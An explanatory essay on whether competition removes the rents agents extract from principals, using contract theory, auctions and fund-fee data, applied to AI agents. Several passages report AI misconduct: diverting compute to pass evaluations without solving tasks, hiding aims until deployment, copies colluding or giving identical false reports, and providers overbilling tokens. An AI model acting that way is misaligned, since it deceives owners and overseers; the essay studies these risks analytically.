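# Whether competition compresses the rents that agents extract from principals

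## The question, and what counts as a rent

People who own wealth often pay others to manage it. Economists call this an agency relationship, in which an *agent*, such as a fund manager, a trader or an AI system, acts on behalf of a *principal*, here usually the owner. Agents tend to know things about the work that principals don't, and this can let them collect more than the work costs. One might expect competition between agents to remove that surplus. Whether this happens is also important for AI, since AI agents are cheap to run and easy to copy.

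Suppose an owner with $1 million pays a manager 1% a year, or $10,000. Salaries, data and office space for the account cost the manager $3,000, and she would want another $1,000 to prefer this client to the next best use of her time. She would therefore do the work for $4,000. The remaining $6,000 is *rent*, meaning pay or profit above the least the recipient would have accepted to do the work. If w is the agent's expected pay, c the cost of the work and u what the agent could earn elsewhere, the agent accepts whenever w − c is at least u, and the rent is w − c − u.

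*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard model, which goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström. The contract has to be good enough for the agent to accept. It also has to make the agent, once hired and unobserved, choose the effort that the principal wants. A contract that meets the second condition can pay the agent more than the first requires.

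The $6,000 could have several origins. If the manager is the only one in the region with a licence, she can charge $10,000 even to an owner who has read her accounts. This is a *monopoly rent*, which comes from a lack of rivals and doesn't depend on what the principal can observe. An *agency rent* is one that an agent earns because the principal cannot fully see what the agent knows or does. Suppose there are plenty of managers, some of whom would do the job for $4,000 while others need $10,000, and the owner cannot tell them apart. An owner who wants to be sure of hiring somebody offers $10,000, and a low-cost manager keeps the difference. This is an *information rent*, an agency rent that comes from private knowledge. Agency rents can also come from hidden effort. Diligent and lazy managers both have good and bad years, so the owner may have to promise a bonus large enough to make diligence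 worthwhile.

As a rough test, monopoly rent is whatever rent would remain if the owner could see everything, and agency rent is whatever would remain if the agent faced many identical rivals. Real fees include both, and we can't work out the proportions from the fee alone.

The manager's profit does not measure the rent either. Rivals may spend the $6,000 on advertising and sales staff to win the account, so that neither the owner nor the winner ends up with it. This is called *rent dissipation*. Some of the manager's apparent costs may also be someone else's rent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) cites earlier research that found a pay premium in finance after 1990 that the usual factors could not explain. Colliard and Zhao think the premium is probably an agency rent, because incentive pay is so common in the industry. If so, part of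 the manager's $3,000 goes to analysts who would have worked for less.

Agency *cost* is broader than agency rent, because an agent can impose large costs on the principal without earning any rent. Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined agency cost in 1976 as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from the ones the principal would have made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this definition to AI agents. An owner who pays an auditor $500 to check on the manager, for example, bears an agency cost, but the manager gains nothing from it.

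### How the question reached AI

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, started the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019), though he didn't use the word "rent". He expected an AI catastrophe to unfold slowly, rather than consist of one malicious system taking everybody by surprise. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, but much of what people want is hard to measure, so the world would increasingly pursue proxies instead. In one of his examples, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to affect the world, but eventually their only advisers are ones who manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect. He also feared that training would produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would score well in training, because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence, and early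 on they would mostly make themselves useful.

The economist Robin Hanson took this to be a claim about agency. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he thought it plausible that agency losses scale with activity. If agents help us do twice as much, we lose about twice as much to imperfect agency and they collect about twice as much rent, but we still come out ahead. On his reading, Christiano needed the losses to outgrow the gains until people were worse off than before, and Hanson knew of nothing in the literature to support that. The literature does find that agency gets harder when agents can hide more, when results are noisier, when agents are more unusual, and when they can coordinate more easily, but not that smarter agents are worse, other things equal. Most of its models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents in them are modest. Hanson gave the example of a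 rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who has to hire people to run the kingdom, and suspected that the child does better when the candidates are more capable.

Christiano answered in the comments that in these models the principal is also perfectly rational. If the principal's reasoning has limits and the agent's does not, he expected losses like those from unequal information. He thought the child's trouble starts when the king next door gets much smarter advisers, because the child must then defer more and more to its own advisers. Hanson replied that only particular kinds of information cause agency problems, such as what an agent knows about its own ability and effort. He saw no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of that information.

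In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) asked Christiano whether his story implied enormous rents. He said it did not, and that ordinary rents would be enough, because they make AI systems collectively richer and people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their absolute wealth. This removes much of the disagreement with Hanson, although Carlier and Davidson accept that Christiano's original wording invited Hanson's reading.

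They also doubted that the literature gave strong evidence for either side. Small changes in a model's assumptions change the best contract, so results for one setting may not hold in another. The models also rarely have a principal who is weaker than the agent. After a long search and conversations with several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson had found two papers in which the principal is the less rational party. Hanson had said that some such models exist and show no huge added rents, but two papers are limited evidence.

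Carlier and Davidson identify one force that could raise AI rents and one that could lower them. More complex tasks are harder to monitor and leave larger rents, so rents should rise if AI agents take on work that people cannot follow. But copying an AI system is far easier than training another person, and a principal who can auction a job among near-identical agents can pick the one with the smallest rent. Both forces also appear in finance theory. In Biais and Landier's model in *Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents*, agents deliberately acquire complex skills because complex work pays larger rents, and competition from older agents only partly restrains them, since old and young agents are imperfect substitutes.

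AI may not make monitoring easier, even though engineers can in principle record everything a program does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives two reasons: models hold task-relevant information in internal representations that people cannot read directly, and close monitoring is expensive. I think this describes present systems accurately, but it gives little indication of how large the resulting rents are.

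The sharpest objection came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer, in the comments on Carlier and Davidson's post. The post had said that agents will get some rents whenever interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai replied that agents who could gain by shirking should compete for the work by accepting lower pay until no rent is left, and that some textbook models have diverging interests and imperfect monitoring but no rent. If rents appear only where competition is weak, Wei Dai argued, "monopoly rent" seems a better name, and the idea might not apply to AI at all. Carlier and Davidson agreed that they had gone too far and changed "will" to "could", but they still thought rents likely in practice, because removing them entirely would take nearly perfect competition. Wei Dai then asked for a model in which imperfect monitoring produces a rent by itself, even when agents have plenty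 of rivals. Contract theory has such models, which depend on limits to how far a principal can punish an agent for failure.

Hanson also objected to the post, which said he believed the literature is strong evidence against very high rents. He answered that he had only put the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. He added that anyone can make the charge of brittleness against any economic theory. He has a point, but an owner can't work out how much to expect to pay from knowing who bears the burden of argument.

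### Who could hold the rent of an AI agent

A human manager who earns a rent keeps it or shares it with an employer. With an AI agent there are more candidates.

The agent Christiano worried about is the AI system itself. AI systems draw no wage, but Carlier and Davidson suggest substituting computing power, so that the rent is whatever capacity the system can use for its own purposes. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models a firm that gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent splits it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and a score from the unauthorised task, so it diverts capacity until one more unit would lose it as much from lower profit as it would gain from a higher score.

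Market prices restrain diversion in Pinter's model. When agents divert more, firms have less use for workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin. But this restraint is weaker because diversion also raises the risk of a loss that reduces all firms' income without affecting the agent's score. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied fairly low diversion. Those answers are guesses by the kind of system under study, so they are more useful for illustrating how Pinter's model behaves than as measurements. The agent also cannot save its score as wealth. Carlier and Davidson note that a system has trouble carrying a rent forward if its owner switches it off after each task. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest.

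The developer is a more familiar claimant. Providers of language models commonly charge by the token, a short piece of text, and customers cannot see how the model produced the tokens on their bill. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens. The provider could report that the same word took four tokens and charge double. The paper's remedy is to charge by the character, which the customer can count.

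Better monitoring does not always shrink the developer's rent, though. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) treats the provider as an agent who might secretly use a cheaper model than the customer wants. Affordable inspection that reveals which model was used prevents this. But inspection can also make an expensive model worth buying when it wasn't before, and the provider may then earn a larger information rent. In the paper's experiments, the most expensive model, GPT-4o, became the customer's best choice only when inspection was possible.

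The firm that deploys an AI system can also gain at its client's expense. Kurz and colleagues studied a wealth manager who is both the client's agent and the AI system's principal. They simulated eight decisions for invented clients, using real exchange rates and bond yields, and had the system maximise a weighted mix of client and manager outcomes. In six of the eight, it chose a more expensive service tier than the one best for the client. Clients gave up between €1,178 and €2,264, and the manager gained between €3,062 and €10,381. The manager's figure includes a value for service quality, so it is not all cash, and the authors chose the weights. The system did what the firm told it to do, so an owner who checked only whether it followed instructions would have found nothing wrong.

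Employees of that firm may also take part of the rent. Colliard and Zhao model workers who earn a bonus when a project succeeds. A better machine makes success more likely even when the worker shirks, so the firm has to offer a larger rent to get any effort. This lasts until the machine is good enough to replace the worker.

Finally, a third party may pay to influence the agent, as a fund company might pay a broker to recommend its funds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an advertisement in ChatGPT. This is quite different from paying for a slanted answer. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company selects advertisements in a system separate from the one that writes replies. OpenAI's advertising business had reached an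 annualized $1 billion by the end of August, so advertisers are evidently willing to pay for access to users.

It matters to the owner who holds the rent, because the remedies differ. A cheaper rival can undercut a developer's margin but has much less effect on a payment from a third party, which never appears in the fee and may even make the service look cheap. A developer's rent also stays with people, and an owner with shares in the developer gets some of it back. If an AI system could keep and reinvest a rent, the money would not stay with people, and only that case leads directly to Christiano's worry.

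### Why finance is the test case

The value of most agents' work is hard to measure. Investment managers are an exception, and the law makes many of them publish what they charge. A fund's *expense ratio* is its yearly charges as a percentage of the money invested in it. Measuring what investors actually pay requires an *asset-weighted average*, in which each fund counts in proportion to the money it holds. If one fund holds $90 million and charges 0.1%, and another holds $10 million and charges 1%, the simple average is 0.55% but the asset-weighted average is 0.19%.

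There are also thousands of managers, so a shortage of rivals cannot explain every high fee. Managers can be compared with an alternative that needs almost no skill. A *passive owner* holds the market, usually through an index fund, without trying to beat it. The *gross return* is the return before all payments to agents, and the *net return* is what remains after them. *Excess return*, or alpha, is return above that of a passive portfolio with the same risk. A manager who charges far more than an index fund and earns no excess return is paid more than the investment results justify. Some of the excess return that does exist goes to *informed traders*, who profit from knowing something before it is in the price, sometimes at the expense of passive owners.

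Finance also provides the case that Carlier and Davidson found missing from theory. Households usually understand much less about investing than the managers of the funds they pick, and decades of fee records show how those households fared.

Extending the argument from fund managers to AI agents assumes, among other things, that contracts can be enforced and that the owner can measure the result. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, objected to Hanson that the agency literature presupposes institutions able to detect and punish abuse, and that nobody should count on this with very powerful AI agents. Measurement may also be harder, because an owner learns a fund's return every year, while the quality of legal advice or a research plan may stay unclear for a long time. The remedies may not carry over either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*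 argues that incentive pay, the usual remedy for a manager who doesn't serve the owner's interests, does not work on an artificial agent.

The assumption about rivalry is the most doubtful. A *replicable agent* is one that can be copied at a cost far below the value of its work. If one developer owns a million copies, it has no reason to let them undercut each other, so they don't act as a million competitors. Copying makes labour abundant, but this leads to low prices only if there are rival developers, or owners who can run a model themselves.

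### The retained share

The *retained share* is the fraction of the gross return that the owner keeps after fees and losses to better-informed traders. It equals (g − f − l) / g, where g is the gross return, f the fees and l the losses, all as percentages of the owner's wealth.

In the earlier example, the owner has $1 million. If, ignoring trading losses, the market returns 6% and the manager earns 6.5% before fees at the same risk, the gain is $65,000. The manager takes $10,000 and the owner keeps $55,000, a retained share of about 85%. An index fund charging 0.1% would have left the owner $59,000 out of $60,000, or about 98%.

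The owner kept none of the *excess* return. The manager added $5,000 to what the market would have paid but charged $10,000, so the owner also gave up $5,000 of the market's return. Had the fee been $5,000, the owner would have kept 92% of the total return but still none of the excess. So "agents keep everything they add" and "owners keep nearly everything" can both be true of the same market, and an argument about AI and rents can go wrong because one side means the total return and the other means the excess.

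The figure also depends on how high returns are. With inflation at 2.5%, the manager's 6.5% return is about 4% in real terms, so a 1% fee takes a quarter of the real return, compared with 15% of the nominal one. A high retained share also does not guarantee the owner a constant fraction of the world's wealth, which is what matters for forecasts about human ownership. An owner who keeps 98% of a 6% return still falls behind anyone who earns 10% and reinvests it.

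## When competition between agents removes their rent

Competition can remove most of the rent of an agent who hides its cost, and a few bidders are often enough. The principal can sometimes remove more by comparing agents who know similar things, but the agents might then collude. Rivals can't remove the rent by underbidding in the standard model of the kind Wei Dai asked for, where the agent hides its effort and has no money to lose.

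### Hidden effort

Suppose an owner hires an agent for a project that either succeeds or fails. The agent can work, which costs it 6 (all amounts are in thousands of dollars), or shirk, which costs nothing. Working raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. The owner sees only the result. The agent has no savings, so the owner can withhold pay but can't impose a fine, a constraint economists call *limited liability*.

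The cheapest contract that gets the agent to work pays nothing for failure and w for success. The agent expects 0.8w − 6 if it works and 0.5w if it shirks. Working is at least as good as shirking only if 0.3w is at least 6, so the contract sets w at 20. Expected pay is then 0.8 × 20 = 16, which leaves the agent 10 after the cost of its effort. If it could earn nothing elsewhere, all 10 is rent.

*The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) gives the general formula. If effort costs ψ and raises the chance of success from π₀ to π₁, pay on success is ψ/(π₁ − π₀) and the rent is π₀ψ/(π₁ − π₀). The owner has to leave the agent this *limited-liability rent* because the agent would get the same amount by shirking under the same contract, here 0.5 × 20 = 10.

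Now a rival offers to do the job for 15 on success instead of 20. The rival would rather work at that price than go without the job, since it would gain 12 − 6 = 6 by working and has no better alternative. But once hired, it would shirk, because shirking would gain it 7.5. If success is worth 100 to the owner, she expects to keep 0.8 × 80 = 64 under the original contract but 0.5 × 85 = 42.5 with the rival, so she should turn the rival down.

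Even a thousand such rivals would not change the rent, because the number of rivals does not appear in the formula. The owner also already has all the bargaining power in the model, since she makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so competition between agents could hardly strengthen her position. The rent exists because she cannot see effort, not because the agent has a monopoly. If she could see effort, she would pay 6 for it and the rent would disappear.

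Rivals may still dissipate the rent by spending up to 10 on the contest for the job, but the owner pays 16 either way.

The rent can also stop the owner from buying effort at all. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.3. If the owner could see effort, she would pay for it whenever success was worth more than 20. Because she cannot, she has to pay 16 rather than 6, and she does so only when success is worth more than about 53. When success is worth between 20 and 53, she lets the agent shirk, and nobody earns a rent. The absence of a rent may therefore mean that the owner has given up on getting good work.

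An error in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* illustrates this. In its example, a mine owner receives $2,000 if a worker finds gold and $500 otherwise. The worker finds gold with probability 2/3 by working hard and 1/3 by shirking. Hard work costs 10 units of satisfaction, and pay of w dollars gives √w units. The paper sets the bonus for finding gold at $100 and puts the owner's expected profit at about $1,433, up from $1,000 without a bonus. But working hard raises the probability of getting the bonus by only 1/3, so a $100 bonus adds an expected √100/3, or about 3.3 units, for working hard, well below the 10 units it costs. The bonus would have to be $900 to induce hard work, which would reduce the owner's expected profit to $900, so she does better to pay nothing and accept the shirking.

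### What does remove the rent

Suppose the agent does have savings, and pays 10 up front for a job that pays 20 on success. It now expects 16 − 6 − 10 = 0. Its incentive to work is unchanged, because it doesn't get the 10 back whether it works or not. If one agent offers 8 for the job, a rival will offer 9, and so on until the rent is gone. So Wei Dai's argument is right about agents who can pay to get the job, but it fails for agents who can only accept lower wages.

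In Laffont and Martimort's model, each unit of savings the agent can afford to lose reduces its rent by one unit, so an agent with savings of 4 keeps a rent of 6 instead of 10. A rich enough agent could buy the whole project. If success is worth 100, the agent would pay 74 up front, keep whatever the project earns, and just cover its effort.

Labour economists had a similar argument about unemployment. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz proposed in 1984 that employers who can't watch workers all the time pay them an *efficiency wage*, which is higher than the going rate, so that workers have something to lose if caught shirking. At that wage more people want jobs than there are jobs, and the unemployed can't get hired by offering to work for less, because employers expect that they would then shirk. Critics replied that new workers could post a bond and forfeit it if caught shirking. Competition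 for jobs would then push up the bonds until no rent remained.

Two common objections to bonds are that many workers don't have the money and that an employer who holds a bond gains by accusing honest workers of shirking. A contest between workers can help with false accusations. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) explain in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* that an employer who has promised a fixed prize to the best performer must pay it to somebody, and so gains nothing by marking everyone down.

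An AI system has no savings to forfeit. If it wanted something that the owner had to provide, such as computing power, it would be in the position of the agent who keeps the full 10. Its developer has money and could promise a refund whenever the system fails. The owner would then rely on the developer's effort, and the size of the refund would determine how much rent the developer keeps.

Agents with savings may still dislike risk. Laffont and Martimort show that the owner then pays the agent extra for bearing it. The extra pay only compensates the agent, leaving it no better off than if it had refused the job, so the owner bears an agency cost but the agent earns no rent. Wei Dai was therefore also right that some textbook models combine imperfect monitoring with no rent.

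Better monitoring reduces the rent even when the agent has no wealth. Suppose an audit catches half of all shirkers, who get no pay. A shirker then expects 0.25w instead of 0.5w, where w is the pay on success, so the owner can cut w from 20 to about 10.9. Expected pay falls to 8.7 and the rent to 2.7. The audit is worth buying if it costs less than 7.3.

Auditing AI agents may cost more than that. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a supervisor hands parts of a task to several AI agents. Each agent works from its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, so the supervisor doesn't automatically see what the agents have read. A human supervisor could ask for all of it, but might need longer to check it than to do the task. A language model supervisor reads faster, but the agents' combined records may not fit in its context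 window.

AI developers can also change what the agent wants, which employers of people mostly cannot do. If a developer trains an agent to value success as much as it would value a payment of 20, the agent works without any bonus. But it is hard to know whether the training succeeded. An AI system might hide its real aims until after deployment, which the same paper classes as hidden information rather than hidden effort. The owner then has to find out what the agent wants rather than whether it is working, and good test results may not be enough to tell her.

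### Hidden cost

In the earlier example, the owner offered 10 because she couldn't tell managers who would work for 4 from those who need 10, and a low-cost manager kept a rent of 6. She could instead offer 4 and risk a refusal. If both kinds of manager are equally common and the service is worth V to her, offering 10 gives her V − 10, while offering 4 gives her V − 4 half the time. She should offer 10 only if V is more than 16. If V is less than 16, she does better by offering 4, which avoids the rent but leaves her without a manager half the time.

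A low-cost manager earns a rent by posing as a high-cost one. If the size of the job can vary, the owner can make this less attractive by giving high-cost managers a smaller job at a higher rate. She gets less work out of the high-cost managers than she would like, but she can pay low-cost managers less.

Inviting a second bidder helps more. Suppose two managers bid, the lower bid wins, and the winner receives the amount of the higher bid. If both have the same costs, the winner is paid exactly that cost, 4 or 10, and earns no rent. The winner keeps 6 only when one has a low cost and the other a high one, which happens half the time, so the average rent is 3. The average rent was also 3 under a fixed offer of 10, since only half of managers have low costs, but the owner paid 10 every time. With two bidders she pays an average of 8.5, because she is more likely to find a low-cost manager.

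More bidders bring the rent down further. Suppose n agents bid, and each one's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. Agents do best to bid their true cost, because an agent's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it receives. The n costs divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, which all have the same average length, 1/(n + 1). So the lowest cost is 1/(n + 1) on average, the second-lowest is 2/(n + 1), and the winner's expected rent is the difference:

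expected rent = 2/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

With two bidders the rent is 1/3, with nine it is 0.1, and with ninety-nine it is 0.01. (It remains half of what the owner pays, but only because costs in this example can go all the way down to zero.)

The result doesn't depend on the second-price rule. *Tutorial on Robust Auction Design* (Brooks and Du, 2021) derives rents from each bidder's chance of winning. Its bidders are buyers, but the same algebra works for agents who sell their services. An agent with cost x wins if all n − 1 rivals have higher costs, which has probability (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. Integrating this probability from c to 1 gives the expected rent of an agent with cost c, which is (1 − c)ⁿ/n. Averaging over c and multiplying by n gives a total expected rent of 1/(n + 1), as before. Any auction that picks the lowest-cost agent and leaves nothing to an agent with cost 1 has the same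 expected rent, including one that pays the winner its own bid.

The winner's rent is the gap between its cost and that of its closest rival, so extra bidders reduce the rent only if their costs are close to the winner's. If one developer can do a task for 0.1 and a thousand others can do it for 0.5, the rent is 0.4. If two independent developers can both do it for 0.1, the rent is zero, even if nobody else bids.

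A buyer often cannot observe a firm's costs or its effort to reduce them. *Auctioning Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1987) studies this problem when several firms bid for a project. Each firm knows more than the buyer about its own future cost, and the winner can then invest in lowering that cost. In the best auction, the winner receives a fixed payment and bears a share of any cost overrun. The fixed payment is smaller when the second-lowest announced cost is lower, so a close rival saves the buyer money. The share of overruns depends on the winner's own announcement, and firms that announce a low cost bear more. Competition therefore lowers the price without removing the winner's incentive to reduce costs. But a firm needs money to cover its share of an overrun, so this auction is of little help when agents have no wealth.

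All these auctions have one owner and many agents. *Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent* (Briceño-Arias, Hernández-Santibáñez and Moreno-Garrido, 2026) studies the reverse case, in which two principals compete to hire one agent who can work for only one of them. In equilibrium, both offers are equally good for the agent because each principal has to match the other's. If the agent's work is worth 30 to one principal and 20 to the other, and both can see what it does, the agent gets at least 20, however little the work costs it. An AI model that anyone can copy isn't scarce in this way, but access to it may be if the developer restricts it or computing power runs short.

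### Comparing agents

An owner with several agents can learn about one from the results of another. Bengt Holmström pointed out in 1982 that this is the only merit of a contract that sets agents against each other. If their results depend on shared conditions, one agent's result is evidence of the conditions the other faced. Otherwise, the comparison only adds noise. In 1985 Andrei Shleifer applied the idea to regulated monopolies. If a regulator bases each firm's price on the costs of similar firms elsewhere, a firm can't get a higher price by letting its own costs rise. Fleckinger and colleagues give the example of OFWAT, the British water regulator, which uses statistical comparisons between companies to set their price caps.

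Comparing agents' results can remove the limited-liability rent. Suppose two agents each do the project from the earlier example. Each still succeeds with probability 0.8 by working and 0.5 by shirking, but they share some of their luck, so that a shirker never succeeds when a diligent rival fails. If both work, each is the only one to succeed 6% of the time. The owner pays 100 to an agent who is the only one to succeed, and nothing otherwise. When both work, each expects a payment of 6, which just covers its effort. An agent who shirks while the other works expects nothing. The rent falls from 10 to zero, even though neither agent has any savings.

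Two copies of the same AI model are close to the extreme case, in which all luck is shared. Comparison can fail completely in that case if the agents have nothing to lose, although one might expect it to work best there. Two diligent copies always succeed or fail together, so neither can earn a prize for succeeding alone. A copy that shirks sometimes fails alone, which reveals the shirking, but the owner can't fine it. Pay on success goes back to 20 and the rent to 10. Fleckinger's *Correlation and relative performance evaluation* reaches the related result that, under limited liability, higher correlation tends to favour paying agents for their joint performance over paying them for beating each other.

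The owner can get around this by treating the copies differently. *Relative Performance Evaluation and Limited Liability* finds that comparison may be worthless if all agents have the same contract, but can reduce rents if the owner asks them for different levels of effort. In the example, the owner could ask one copy for low effort and pay it nothing, then pay the other 20 whenever it succeeds and the low-effort copy fails. The other copy expects 6 if it works, because this happens 30% of the time, and nothing if it shirks. Its rent is again zero. Few firms would employ a person to do a job badly as a benchmark, but an extra run of an AI model may be cheap enough. The low-effort copy must not fail on purpose, however, because the other copy could then shirk and still collect 20 half the time.

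### Taking the whole surplus

Comparing agents can also reveal their hidden costs, in theory completely. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows when a seller can earn as much from informed bidders as if she knew exactly what each would pay. The same reasoning applies to an owner who wants to hire agents at cost.

The theorem requires each agent to be one of a finite number of types, such as low-cost and high-cost. An agent's type must also affect its beliefs about its rivals, in such a way that no type's beliefs equal a weighted sum of the other types' beliefs with nonnegative weights. The owner must know how types and beliefs are related, and agents must care only about their expected income and be able to pay whatever the contract requires. Under these conditions, the owner can design an auction in which agents are willing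 to take part and report truthfully, and earn no rent.

The proof uses side bets. Suppose two managers each have a cost of either 4 or 10, and each thinks there is a 75% chance that the other has the same cost. The owner hires whoever reports the lower cost, tosses a coin if they tie, and pays the reported cost. Without a bet, a low-cost manager facing an honest rival could gain by claiming 10. The manager would be hired if the rival's cost was 10 and the manager won the coin toss, and would then be paid 6 above cost, for an expected gain of 0.25 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.75.

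So the owner attaches a bet to every claim of 10. The manager receives 0.375 if the rival also claims 10, and pays 1.125 if the rival claims 4. A manager whose cost is 10 breaks even on this bet, because its rival probably has a high cost too. A low-cost manager who makes the same claim loses 0.75 on average, which cancels the gain from lying, so neither kind of manager earns a rent.

The stakes rise quickly as the managers' costs become less closely related. If the chance that both managers have the same cost is 51% rather than 75%, the bet has to be about $36,000 against $37,500, for a job that costs at most $10,000. At 50.1% the stakes are around $374,000, and at exactly 50% no bet works. Because of this sensitivity, Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, doubts that the theorem explains any contract people actually use.

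Brooks and Du raise the same problem and add that the owner needs very precise knowledge of what agents believe. If she is slightly wrong, agents who should break even could lose millions on average. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) reports that Robert, an economist, showed the result also fails if agents have limited liability or dislike risk. The paper adds that it fails if payments depend only on the bids, as in most ordinary auctions. In *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, Heifetz and Neeman (2006) dispute how typical the favourable case is. They found that the earlier claims depended on which set of beliefs theorists had allowed, and in particular on that set not being convex, which means that a mixture of two allowed cases might not itself be allowed.

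Copies of one AI model avoid the problem of enormous stakes, because what one copy can do is very strong evidence of what another can do. The owner hardly needs a bet, since if one copy reports a cost of 4 and another reports 10, at least one report is false. But this comparison fails if all the copies give the same false report.

### Collusion between agents

In the example with side bets, suppose each manager always claims a cost of 10. A low-cost manager who told the truth would get the job for 4 and earn nothing. By claiming 10, the manager gets the job half the time at a profit of 6 and also wins the side bet, for an expected gain of 3.375. Lying is therefore the best reply to a rival who lies. The managers don't need to agree on this or even speak to each other. Glover calls this tacit collusion, and notes that contracts linking agents' pay often create such a second equilibrium, which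 the agents may prefer.

The prize for being the only one to succeed is weak in a different way, because both agents gain if they agree to shirk. Each is then the only success 15% of the time and expects 15 for doing nothing, whereas if both work, each just covers its effort. But an agent who works while its rival shirks expects 30 − 6 = 24, so each is tempted to break the agreement. Fleckinger and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would gain from cooperating. The temptation to defect protects the owner unless the agents can enforce a deal, for instance through side payments or because they will meet again.

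That protection may be weak when the agents are copies. Two copies with the same instructions are likely to make the same choice, so one may never get the chance to profit from the other's shirking. AI agents have also colluded in pricing experiments without being told to.

Collusion weakens the Cremer and McLean result as well. Without collusion, the owner can leave agents no rent as soon as their costs are even slightly correlated, but has to leave them an ordinary information rent if the costs are uncorrelated. Laffont and Martimort showed in 2000 that this jump disappears when agents can make side agreements, so a slight correlation helps the owner only slightly.

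Glover surveys several defences against collusion. The owner can reward an agent for confessing, which gives each agent a reason to break a collusive arrangement. She can also use contracts that make honest work the best choice whatever the others do. A second-price auction has this property, although bidders who can make binding agreements may still rig it. If she has to write one contract for a wide range of situations, it is often best to pay agents for their own results without comparing them.

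Cooperation between agents can sometimes reduce their rent when underbidding could not, because the agents can monitor each other when the owner can't. Suppose two agents with independent luck can see each other's effort and enforce a joint decision about whether to work. The owner pays each of them about 15.4 if both projects succeed and nothing otherwise. If both work, this happens 64% of the time, and each expects about 9.8, or 3.8 after the effort cost of 6. If both shirk, it happens 25% of the time, and each also expects about 3.8, so the pair is willing to work. Each agent's rent is 3.8, compared with 10 when the owner dealt with them separately.

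Most of the features that distinguish AI agents from human ones could move rents in either direction:

| Feature of AI agents | Lowers rents if | Raises rents if |
|---|---|---|
| Copying is cheap | rival developers, or owners themselves, can run the copies | one developer controls them all |
| The agent has no savings | the developer promises refunds for failure | nobody with money stands behind the agent |
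| Training shapes what the agent wants | the owner can check that it values success | it can hide other aims until deployment |
| Software can keep records of its work | an audit costs less than the rent it removes | the important information is in internal states that people can't read |
| Copies know similar things | the owner can compare reports, or use an idle copy as a benchmark | the copies collude or give the same false report |

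## Why informed traders can profit in a competitive market

In the contracts discussed so far, the person who hired the agent pays the rent. Informed traders can also take money from people who never hired them, by buying shares from them that are about to rise and selling them shares that are about to fall. Competition between informed traders reduces their profits, but some gross profit has to remain as long as information is costly.

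### Sharpe's arithmetic

*The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) defines a passive investor as one who holds every security in the market in proportion to its value, so a company that makes up 3% of the market also makes up 3% of the portfolio. It defines all other investors as active.

Suppose the shares in a market are worth $100 billion and return 6% in a year, and passive investors own $40 billion of them. Before costs, passive investors earn 6%, because they hold a slice of the whole market. Active investors, who own the other $60 billion, must also average 6%, because the two groups together earn the market's return. If half of the active money earns 8%, the other half earns 4%.

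Active investors pay more for research and trading than passive investors do. If the market returns 6%, and active investors pay 1% in costs while passive investors pay 0.1%, the average active dollar earns 5% after costs and the average passive dollar earns 5.9%. This follows from the definitions alone, however skilled the active investors are. If all of them got a better AI system, their average return before costs would still equal the market's.

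Sharpe accepted that some managers beat the market after costs, and that professionals as a group could do so if individuals who pick their own shares lost enough. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, adds that many investors who aren't passive trade for reasons other than profit. For example, pension funds hedge their liabilities, and central banks buy bonds to manage the economy. Informed traders can therefore profit as a group, because their gains don't have to come from each other.

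Passive owners are exposed to this only when they trade. Sharpe acknowledged in a footnote that they sometimes have to, and that active managers may then gain at their expense. Pedersen's article is mostly about this exception. Companies issue new shares and buy back existing ones, so an owner who does nothing soon stops holding the market. A portfolio of every US share listed in 1926, left alone, would have made up only about 60% of the market ten years later. To keep matching the market, a passive owner would have had to trade about 5.3% of the market's value in an average year between 1926 and 2015.

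New issues are a bad deal for passive owners even when the shares are cheap on average. Suppose passive owners hold half the market and ask for half of every initial public offering, in which a company first sells shares to the public. Informed investors ask for shares only when the price looks low, so passive owners get fewer of those shares than they wanted and buy the rest later at a higher price. When the price is too high, passive owners get everything they asked for. New listings made up 1.2% of the market a year, and new shares typically sold for 10–20% below their price once trading began. Pedersen therefore estimates the gap between passive and informed buyers at about 0.18% a year, plus 0.06% for later share sales by listed companies.

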